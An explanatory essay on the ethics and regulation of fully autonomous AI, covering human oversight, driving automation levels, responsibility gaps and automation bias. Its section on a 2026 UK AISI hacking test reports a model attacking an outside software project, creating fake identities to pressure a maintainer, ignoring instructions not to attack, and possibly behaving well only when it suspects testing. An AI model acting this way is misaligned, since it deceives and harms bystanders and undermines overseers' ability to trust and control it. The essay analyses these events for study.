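# Fully Autonomous AI in Contact with People: The Ethical and Regulatory Dispute over Human Control

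## What operating without human control means

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now act on people without anyone approving or watching each action, and others are moving that way. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, and chatbots hold long conversations with people in distress. Utah officials have waived the legal requirements that would otherwise keep software from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). People disagree about how much control humans should keep over such systems and when they should exercise it. One camp wants a person to approve, or at least watch, each consequential action. The other thinks it is enough that a company or a regulator sets limits in advance and can withdraw the system when it goes wrong. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same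 words for different things.

An AI system is fully autonomous when no person approves or watches its individual actions as it takes them. It can still be under ultimate human control, which means that a person or an authority retains the power to stop, override, limit or withdraw it, whether or not anyone is watching. For example, a driverless taxi can be fully autonomous on every trip while its operator can take the whole fleet off the road at any time.

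Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reserve "fully autonomous" for AI that can develop its own objectives and runs without responsible human oversight. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, separates machines that generate their own goals from less autonomous ones, such as self-driving cars, to which people cede significant control within one domain. Arguments against machines that generate their own goals do not automatically apply to a self-driving taxi whose passenger chooses the destination.

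SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the reference document for driving automation, rejects the term "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey users' commands. It also avoids "control", since saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority. Many people have authority over a car with nobody at the wheel, but they exercise it at times other than during the driving itself.

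### Before, during and after

People can control a system before it acts, while it acts and afterwards. Before it acts, they design and test it, set its operating limits (the places, conditions and tasks within which it may act) and decide whether to let it operate at all. While it acts, they can hold each action until someone agrees to it (approval before action) or let the system run while a person watches and can step in (live supervision). Afterwards, they can check all or a sample of its actions (retrospective review), recall the product or withdraw its permit.

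A system that people call fully autonomous has usually lost only one layer of human control, the people who check its individual actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places human oversight inside a structure of staff, management, organisations, regulators and government, and most of the people in that structure never see an individual action. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) allows the state to end its arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions, at any time and for any reason. This gives the state strong power over the whole service but does little for a patient who has already received the wrong tablets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the same weakness in oversight where people only set objectives and review aggregate performance, which scales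 well but catches individual harm late.

For some tasks, the middle layer is impossible. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of emergency braking, where the car acts too fast for a supervisor to correct it. Someone can still set the sensitivity or the trigger distance in advance. Baum and Laux count this as continuing human control only if the person can look at how the system behaved and revise the limits. Otherwise, they consider the setting part of the design.

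### A necessary link or a standby correction

Approval before action and live supervision both involve a person while the system works, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. Their causal test is whether the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. If it cannot, the person is a necessary link in every decision, and the role is constitutive, which Baum and Laux call a gate. If the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, the role is corrective, which they call a switch.

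An older scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, shows how easily a system can move from operating with human control to operating without it. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The levels are adjacent, but if the person doesn't respond because they are asleep, swamped or out of the room, the level 6 computer acts anyway, while the level 5 computer does not.

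The test also settles cases that look ambiguous. A mandatory sign-off counts as human control, even if it has become routine, because no decision takes effect without it. An overnight review of decisions that the organisation releases in the morning also counts, because the reviewer can still stop any of them. A weekly audit of decisions already in force does not count, because it can change only later decisions.

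Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is a necessary part of the process, but Baum and Laux deny that this person is overseeing anything. They require a human overseer to be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They conclude that a well-prepared supervisor with a switch may protect people better than someone who approves each decision perfunctorily, which matters for interpreting the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but also as the slowest, and as one that turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. These positions are closer than they look, because requiring approval has the safer default but wears out the reviewer's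 attention.

The common labels, "human in the loop" for approval and "human on the loop" for live supervision, can mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first label to three separate fields. In aviation, the human was a user who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was a person who authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, it was someone whose responses helped to train a model. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if that person labels training data and never sees a live case. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI add the label "human in command", which comes closer to ultimate human control.

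### The levels of driving automation

The most settled terms for handing a task from a person to a machine come from road vehicles. SAE International distinguishes six levels of driving automation according to who drives and who takes over when the system fails or reaches its operating limits. Researchers have since drawn up similar scales for software agents.

| Level | Name | Who drives | Who takes over in trouble |
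|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, who watches the road while the system handles steering and speed | The person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, within its limits | The person, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within its limits | The system |
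| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a typical driver could drive | The system |

Level 4 matters most here because it is the first level at which nobody has to be ready to take over. At level 3 nobody needs to watch the road, but somebody must be ready to respond to a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing it. At level 4 the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. In one of SAE's examples, a car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. Anyone aboard is a passenger and may be asleep. To reduce the risk of a crash, the maker may leave out any means of taking over, and a passenger's only control may then be an emergency stop lever.

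SAE classes a vehicle as level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to take over after a failure, even with no one inside. A level 4 vehicle can still use remote assistance, in which a worker does not steer but gives advice when the vehicle signals for help.

SAE reserves the term "full driving automation" for level 5, so a level 4 taxi that works in one city and only in fair weather does not qualify. But the taxi is fully autonomous in the sense that concerns ethicists and regulators, because nobody approves or watches its manoeuvres. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed courses have met the definition of level 4 for decades. Level 4 vehicles that drive on public streets, among strangers, are newer.

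The level is also a weaker guide to safety than people may expect. The manufacturer typically assigns it, no set of tests can conclusively verify it, and SAE does not intend a higher number as a better grade. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE document, treats the level and the operating limits together as a promise from the developer to the public. People can fail to do their part under such a promise. Under SAE's definitions, a person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a level 3 car is still the one who is supposed to take over.

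### Users, patients and bystanders

SAE's table of user roles covers people in the vehicle and people who run it remotely, but not a cyclist in the next lane, who has less protection than anyone aboard.

Users, patients and bystanders differ morally in what they have agreed to. A user has chosen the system, for example by booking a ride or by opening an app and accepting its terms. Under the Utah agreement, users of Doctronic's renewal service must acknowledge a notice that they are dealing with AI before they can access any of its functions. A patient has agreed to care, perhaps from a particular doctor, which is different from agreeing to software the clinic has bought. A bystander, someone affected by a system without having chosen to use it, has agreed to nothing, and even a well-informed passenger cannot consent for a pedestrian. Only someone entitled to act for the public, normally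 a legislature or a regulator, can therefore permit exposing bystanders to a new risk, and people who never signed anything must be able to seek redress. The Utah agreement expressly leaves third parties free to seek any available legal remedy from the company.

Sometimes the user is also the only person who could correct the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes software agents that ask their own users to approve steps. A private conversation with a chatbot is a clearer example, because nobody else is there to notice if it goes wrong and end it. The safeguard then depends on the user's state of mind.

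A vulnerable person is someone less able to judge, refuse or leave an interaction because of age, illness, disability, distress or dependence. Vulnerability in this sense depends more on the situation than on membership in a fixed class of people. A young child may be unable to judge what a chatbot is. Someone with dementia may be unable to leave the room where a care robot is working. A healthy adult in a suicidal crisis may lose, for a night, abilities they had that afternoon. Dependence is the easiest cause to overlook. A patient may fully understand the software their clinic uses but have no practical way to refuse it because there is no other clinic nearby.

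*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends approval by a person for vulnerable groups, even where looser oversight suffices for everyone else. Without a person watching, however, the system itself must recognise who is vulnerable. One method is to hand over to a human when predefined signs appear. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software in a second Utah pilot must pass a patient to a clinician if the patient shows signs of suicidality or mania, or asks for a handover. These triggers depend on what a patient reveals, and a medical questionnaire is unlikely to show that a patient depends on a single clinic.

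### One prescription renewal under four arrangements

In an invented case, a man of sixty has used the same blood-pressure tablet for years. Software checks his record, asks him some questions and produces a ninety-day renewal. It misses a new drug prescribed by another doctor, and the two drugs together are likely to make him faint. The software and its mistake stay the same in everything that follows.

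Suppose first that a doctor must approve the renewal. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor signs, so the man is protected if the doctor reads the request carefully. If the doctor is away, the man has to wait and may run out of tablets. If the doctor is clearing two hundred requests before lunch, the approval may give the man little protection. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's classification of AI in medical services, has a matching category in which a doctor must implement or reject each recommendation. The association classes this as the lowest of three levels of "autonomous" AI because the software reaches its conclusion without a doctor, even though it cannot act on that conclusion.

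With live supervision, the renewal goes out after a short delay unless a doctor cancels it. This resembles the association's second level, which requires a reasonable opportunity to negate the action first. If the doctor is absent, the patient now gets the tablets anyway. A doctor who is present still needs some reason to look. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that monitoring depends on a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one, and a repeat of a familiar tablet looks neither bad nor unusual. At the association's third level, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. Doctors typically judge its performance over many interventions, which is already close to retrospective review.

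Under retrospective review, doctors read renewals after the pharmacy has received them. If they read every one, a doctor will see this man's and can telephone him, though he may already have fainted. If they read a random 5 percent each month, the chance that anyone sees his is one in twenty. The sample is more useful for checking the software. If ten renewals in a large batch contain the same error, and reviewers always recognise it when they see it, the chance that they find it at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Several months of sampling would probably expose the fault, but only after some patients had received faulty renewals.

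In the last arrangement, no doctor reads any renewal. People exercise control beforehand, for instance by keeping riskier drugs off the permitted list or setting a rule that blocks renewal whenever the record shows a new medicine, and afterward, by responding to complaints. If the man faints while driving, anyone he hits depends on the same controls but has had no say in them.

Even then, a pharmacist may hand over the tablets. Baum and Laux note that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. For example, the same car might need a human to confirm lane changes but choose its route without one. Similarly, the pharmacist is needed to dispense the tablets but has no part in the decision to renew the prescription. A company could say the service has a human in the loop and a critic could call it fully autonomous, and both would be right, because the company is including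 dispensing in the process and the critic is considering only the decision to renew.

Regulators can move a product from one of these arrangements to another without any change to the software, and Utah has planned its pilots that way. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician approves every Doctronic renewal in the first phase, and renewals are reviewed after they are issued only once the results have shown consistent safety.

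## The ethical case for keeping a person in control

Under Utah's plan for Doctronic, a doctor's approval is a precaution that can be dropped if the software has a good safety record. Much of the philosophical case for human control does not depend on such a record. A patient may accept that the software makes fewer mistakes than a busy doctor and still object that nobody answers for the mistakes it does make, or that someone who knows what illness is like should decide about their treatment. Among the main arguments, only the claim that risk grows as people give up control depends on evidence about harm.

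### Responsibility for harm

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the best-known problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). A responsibility gap opens when a machine does harm and no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it.
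2. A machine that learns from experience comes to follow rules that its maker did not write and its user cannot inspect.
3. So when such a machine does harm, it may be unfair to blame either of them.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using learning machines and did not call for it. A demand for human control based on the responsibility gap needs the further premise that it is wrong to expose people to serious harm for which nobody could answer. Robert Sparrow applied a version of this premise to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, the commander did not choose this target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow held that in a just war somebody must be answerable for each killing, and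 concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

That premise is harder to defend outside war. Unlike soldiers, who kill on purpose, a taxi company does not set out to hit anyone, and people already accept some accidents that are nobody's fault, such as those caused by a well-maintained tyre bursting. The most likely reason to treat software differently is that somebody chose to deploy it and earns money from it, but in that case they can be held to account for the accident.

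The premise about foresight is also weaker than it looks. Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted what the machine would do, but ordinary blame usually requires less than predicting the particular act. If a man lets an untrained dog loose in a playground and it bites a child, other parents will blame him even though he couldn't have known which child it would bite. A company that releases prescription software can likewise know that some renewals will miss a dangerous combination of drugs, even if it can't know which patients will be affected, and it decides how hard to guard against that. The remaining gap covers only the kinds of harm that nobody could have anticipated after reasonable testing.

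Daniel Tigard denies that technology opens a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he draws on a distinction between three ways of holding someone responsible: tracing an act to the person's character, asking for reasons, and imposing consequences. If one of these is impossible, the others may still be available, and Tigard regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. After a faulty renewal, the patient can demand an explanation from the company, a regulator can penalise it, and engineers can correct the software. None of this satisfies a widow who wants to know who did wrong, an unmet wish that John Danaher had described in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Tigard's account makes it plausible that people can respond to the harm, but it does not guarantee that there will be a wrongdoer.

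Danaher later defended some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he starts from tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and every option leaves one of them unmet. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it faces such a choice. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences for their own peace of mind. Handing the choice to a machine relieves the doctor without burdening a colleague, but only if everyone then accepts that there is no one to blame. This does not excuse a company whose software missed a drug interaction. A better check would have served everybody, so the failure was not tragic in Danaher's sense.

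Given these replies, the argument supports a rule that nobody may release a system unless an identifiable person or company has agreed to answer for the kinds of harm it can foreseeably cause. This is a weaker requirement than having a person at every step. The law can meet part of it, because courts can sometimes order compensation without finding anyone at fault. Having a person supervise each action helps only if that person can follow what the system is doing; otherwise, they can be blamed for actions they don't control.

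### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It spread quickly, partly because people could endorse it without agreeing on what it required. According to Adewumi and colleagues, more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on weapons beyond such control, and the lawyer Christof Heyns proposed in 2017 that the principle should guide AI in general.

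Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its most influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control their actions if they act from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For machines, this yields two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
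- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The argument for human control has two premises: what a machine does to people should depend on human moral reasons, and someone who understands the machine should be accountable for it. It follows that if a system fails either condition, people should redesign it or not use it.

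In a hypothetical collision, a driverless taxi is carrying a sleeping passenger across a city at night when a woman pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags crosses the road between two junctions. The car's sensors detect her, but its software does not predict that she will enter the lane, so the car brakes late and hits her.

Applying tracking requires first identifying which reasons count. The passenger wants to get home quickly, the company wants to complete trips, and everybody involved has a reason not to injure people, which outweighs the rest. The test is then how the car would have behaved if the facts had been different. If it would have slowed for the same woman at a marked crossing, it was following a rule about crossings and not the reason behind the rule, which is that people on foot are easy to kill. Tracking then fails for pedestrians between junctions, even if the car drives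 well elsewhere. The result would be different if she had stepped from behind a van one metre ahead and the car had already slowed because the van blocked its view. No driver could have stopped in time. The car would have tracked the right reasons, so the collision would not count as a loss of control.

Tracing requires finding one person who knew enough about the risk. The engineer who built the prediction software knew that it handled people between junctions badly, but not that the company had begun to run taxis on this road at night. The manager who approved the night service knew the road but not the weakness. The remote assistant knew neither, and the car never sent a request for help. The staff had all the necessary knowledge between them, but no single person had enough of it, so tracing fails. It would have succeeded if the company had required a safety officer to study the test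 results for this road, understand the weakness and take responsibility for the decision to start, even if that officer was off duty at the time of the crash.

A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. If the officer understood the weakness and launched the service anyway, the system meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, and the officer is to blame. If a car reliably avoids everyone but nobody at the company understands why, it meets only the tracking condition.

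The tracking and tracing conditions can therefore be met with nobody watching, and a person who is watching may satisfy neither. Someone in the driver's seat who has two seconds to react and no idea what the software has missed adds little to either. On this account, meaningful human control is compatible with full autonomy, provided that people do enough beforehand. Many campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted something very different, which was human judgement about each attack. The demands differ because a weapon, unlike a taxi, is supposed to harm the people it selects.

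Critics can object that tracking may confuse control with performance, since a car that always responds to the right reasons is hard to distinguish from one that drives well. Tracing is easy to fake, because a company can appoint an officer who signs whatever arrives. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the conditions usable in *Meaningful Human Control* (2023). They ask designers, among other things, to state explicitly the morally acceptable limits of a system's operation and to give people only as much responsibility as their ability and authority allow. The second requirement would rule out the officer who merely signs, but someone outside the company would still have to check whether the officer had the time, the test results and the power to say no.

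### Dignity

Another argument for human control would hold even if machines drove or diagnosed perfectly. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give machines roles that call for respect, understanding and love, however well the machines might perform them. Critics of autonomous weapons later made a similar claim about killing. The argument assumes that people are entitled to have decisions affecting their life, health or liberty made by someone who understands what is at stake. It also assumes that software processes information about people without understanding what it means to be ill or afraid. If both assumptions are true, letting software decide alone wrongs the person even when it decides correctly.

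The premise about understanding matches how most researchers describe current systems. Adewumi and colleagues cite work reporting wide agreement that AI will not become a full ethical agent in the near future because it lacks free will and conscious experience. It is harder to tell whether the argument is against full autonomy or against machines as such, and the answer depends on what the machine is doing.

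Hospital software might recommend against putting a patient on a transplant list. Requiring a doctor's approval before the recommendation takes effect removes the objection from dignity, provided that the doctor really considers the patient's situation, because someone who understands has then made the decision. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards does not remove the objection, because nobody considers most patients' cases. Ultimate human control does not remove it either, because an official who could withdraw the software has never heard of this patient. For judgements of this kind, dignity does weigh specifically against full autonomy. It also requires more than tracking and tracing do, because a safety officer who answers for the software in general has not thought about the person being judged.

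The case is different when people are being cared for. Suppose that a grieving man talks to a chatbot at night while a nurse reads along and can step in. The comfort still comes from something that has never lost anyone. If that wrongs him, the nurse's supervision does not help. The objection is then to machine carers as such, like the worry that robots will deprive people of human contact. This argument hardly applies to transport, because people who take a taxi or a lift are not asking to be understood.

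Amanda Sharkey gave the best reply to the dignity argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She accepted that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses of the word, but pointed out that other weapons and technologies do too, and advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. The same is true in civil life. A benefits office that applies a fixed age limit does not consider anyone's circumstances, and a tired official may not either. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, add that an AI agent does not treat people differently because it is hungry or short of sleep, although they also warn that treating everyone alike can disadvantage those who need more help. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the official could have listened and deserves reproach for not doing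 so. That is a fair answer, but it depends mostly on responsibility rather than dignity.

Some people also prefer the machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an on-screen character. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things than those who believed a person did. If dignity includes choosing whom to confide in, it supports a right to ask for a human more clearly than it supports a rule that a human must always be present. For a patient whose only nearby clinic uses the software, that right must include access to an actual person.

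### Whether risk grows with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue from consequences that the more control users give up, the more risks to people arise. Their five-level scale ranks systems by how much an AI model controls the running of a program. An agent at the top level is free to write and run code, and could use that freedom to override human control. They find no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents and that systems which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

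| Level of agent | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including which tool to use | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and whether to continue | What functions exist |
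| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing is reserved to them |

An agent belongs to the top level if it writes and runs its own code, whether or not a person supervises it. A programmer may still read and approve every line before it runs. A driverless taxi that writes no code of its own would rank lower, even with nobody watching it. The proposed ban therefore would not cover the taxi, although the broader claim that risk rises with each level still applies to it.

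To support that claim, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted the promised benefits and feared harms under fourteen values and judged how greater autonomy would affect each. For nine, including safety, security, privacy and truthfulness, they concluded that the risk grows. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they saw benefits that could grow as well.

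The safety argument is the most persuasive part of the ethical case. Steps that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful. People can set limits in advance only for what they think of, while an agent can keep finding processes that fall outside those limits. An agent that uses the same screens and accounts as a person may also set off no alarm. Proponents argue that security worsens sharply at the highest level of autonomy, because below it developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block contact with outsiders. Misplaced trust makes these risks worse, since people are more likely to believe a system's errors if it is usually right.

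These mechanisms are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure harm at any level of autonomy. Their taxonomy can show how harm might grow, but not whether it would exceed the harm that autonomy prevents. In their historical example, computers wrongly indicated in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people exposed the error by checking other warning systems. The case shows that human checks can be invaluable, but a full account would also need the cases in which people made matters worse. Risk also need not rise steadily with autonomy. A level 3 car may be riskier than a level 4 car because it depends on a driver who may have fallen asleep.

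Adewumi and colleagues write that this analysis "observed" that risk increases with autonomy, although that conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement. They add twelve arguments, among them that an AI system may pursue a high score in unintended ways, that its stated reasoning may leave out what drove its answer, and that users come to trust it blindly. Several of the twelve, such as bias, tampering with training data and job losses, also apply to closely supervised systems. Their only figures are counts of AI incidents reported in the international press, compiled by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The count stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after February 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. It does not separate incidents by level of autonomy or adjust for the growth in AI use, and ChatGPT at that time mostly answered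 people's typed questions.

Adewumi and colleagues also respond to published defences of autonomy. To the objection that human involvement slows progress, they reply that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of value, which is an argument about work rather than safety. Other defences cite safety training, including a method from the AI company Anthropic that its developers credited with cutting harmful outputs by 95 percent. Adewumi and colleagues welcome such methods but note that they do not guarantee safety. They ask for "responsible human oversight" but let developers decide what that means in each case, so a company could claim to comply by setting operating limits and checking a monthly sample.

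*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, offers an alternative to the claim that risk rises steadily with autonomy. It ranks agents by the user's role, from operator down to observer, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities and operating environment. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how risky a level is without specifying which system will run at that level and what it will be able to access.

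### The software maintainer

A test in July 2026 provides some of the evidence that the taxonomies lack. To measure how well AI models can attack computer networks, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for 122 runs in all. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes ten runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an unrelated public software project and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

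No one can infer from this episode how often such conduct occurs in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description also implied that the exercise could not be solved within its bounds, although agents sometimes went outside those bounds even when they had everything they needed.

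The incident does bear out part of what Mitchell and colleagues feared. The testers had set limits only for what they had thought of, and the agent found a route they had not foreseen. Nobody was watching the runs live. The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and were noticed on the 28th, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system. UK AISI then ended all the runs within an hour. Ultimate human control worked quickly once somebody looked, but it did not spare the maintainer, a bystander. The code was stopped by a requirement for approval before action, which came from the software project and not from the testers. UK AISI conceded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

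The follow-up investigation fits less well with the idea that risk depends only on the level of autonomy. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the original. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, and the other four in between zero and 1 percent. All eight had much the same freedom to act, so the level of autonomy cannot explain the differences. But because the experiment kept autonomy fixed, it does not measure how much risk an extra degree of autonomy adds.

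Even the low rates are hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training. GPT-6 Astra's figure has a different problem, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

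Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident offline, adding to the model's working notes up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all sixteen, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that this would harm a real person. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. A supervisor who asked the system about its limits would usually have received the right answers, but the model did not act on them. Reading its reasoning might not have helped either. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

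Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, but stresses that the test had disabled safeguards included in the company's generally available models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The company and UK AISI exchanged transcripts and findings, and the evaluation group METR is to review the incident independently.

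UK AISI responded by restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and planning future tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. These are operating limits and a form of live supervision, and none requires a person to approve each step.

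## Whether human supervision prevents harm

A rule that requires a person to supervise an AI system assumes that the person can prevent at least some harm. Sometimes a person does, as when the software maintainer refused the code from Mythos 5. But since at least 1950, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, and much of what they found is discouraging. If supervision usually fails, requiring it takes time and money but rarely protects anyone, which is an argument for removing the person. The strength of that argument depends on why supervision fails, how well the system performs without it and what else could do the supervisor's job.

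### What a supervisor has to do

To prevent harm, a supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide correctly whether to step in, and act in time. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, the supervisor would prevent only about two-thirds of the harm (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Human supervisors find it hard to notice failures because most of the time there are none. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. The problem also grows as systems improve. *Collision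 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

People need time to understand the state of a system they supervise. Bainbridge observed that people who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Researchers now call it situation awareness, and people who only watch tend to lose it. If they suddenly have to take over, they must act on very little information. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

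Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. People usually have to do so when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge thought that only an automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds.

These problems make up the irony of automation. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, and those people then have less practice and know less about what is going on. Bainbridge added that if a computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot properly check those decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need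 the most spending on training.

### Automation bias

A supervisor who has noticed a problem may still decide wrongly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. People may do nothing because the machine raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

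Not every experiment finds such a large effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 9.0 percent among the American public and 3.9 percent among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets' training and experience may have helped them reject bad advice, but they were no more willing than the public to follow good advice. The experiment tested whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they missed a problem because no alert came. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

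People also reject correct output. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked tables of emissions data that an AI had labelled. Those who disliked AI corrected more of its mistakes than those who liked it, but they also changed more labels that were right. They were still more accurate overall. A company that wants vigilant reviewers might therefore do better to hire people who distrust its product, although on a different task their unnecessary corrections could outweigh the benefit of catching more mistakes.

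### Approval fatigue

Approval before action has the safer default, since nothing happens until somebody agrees, but it relies on that person continuing to read each request carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have each told the US government that users grow accustomed to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny, a problem known as approval fatigue. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it, for instance by wearing users down with requests or by giving a harmful action a harmless-looking summary.

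*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for reviewer fatigue among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Fatigue could explain this, but so could better code or reviewers having learned which changes were safe.

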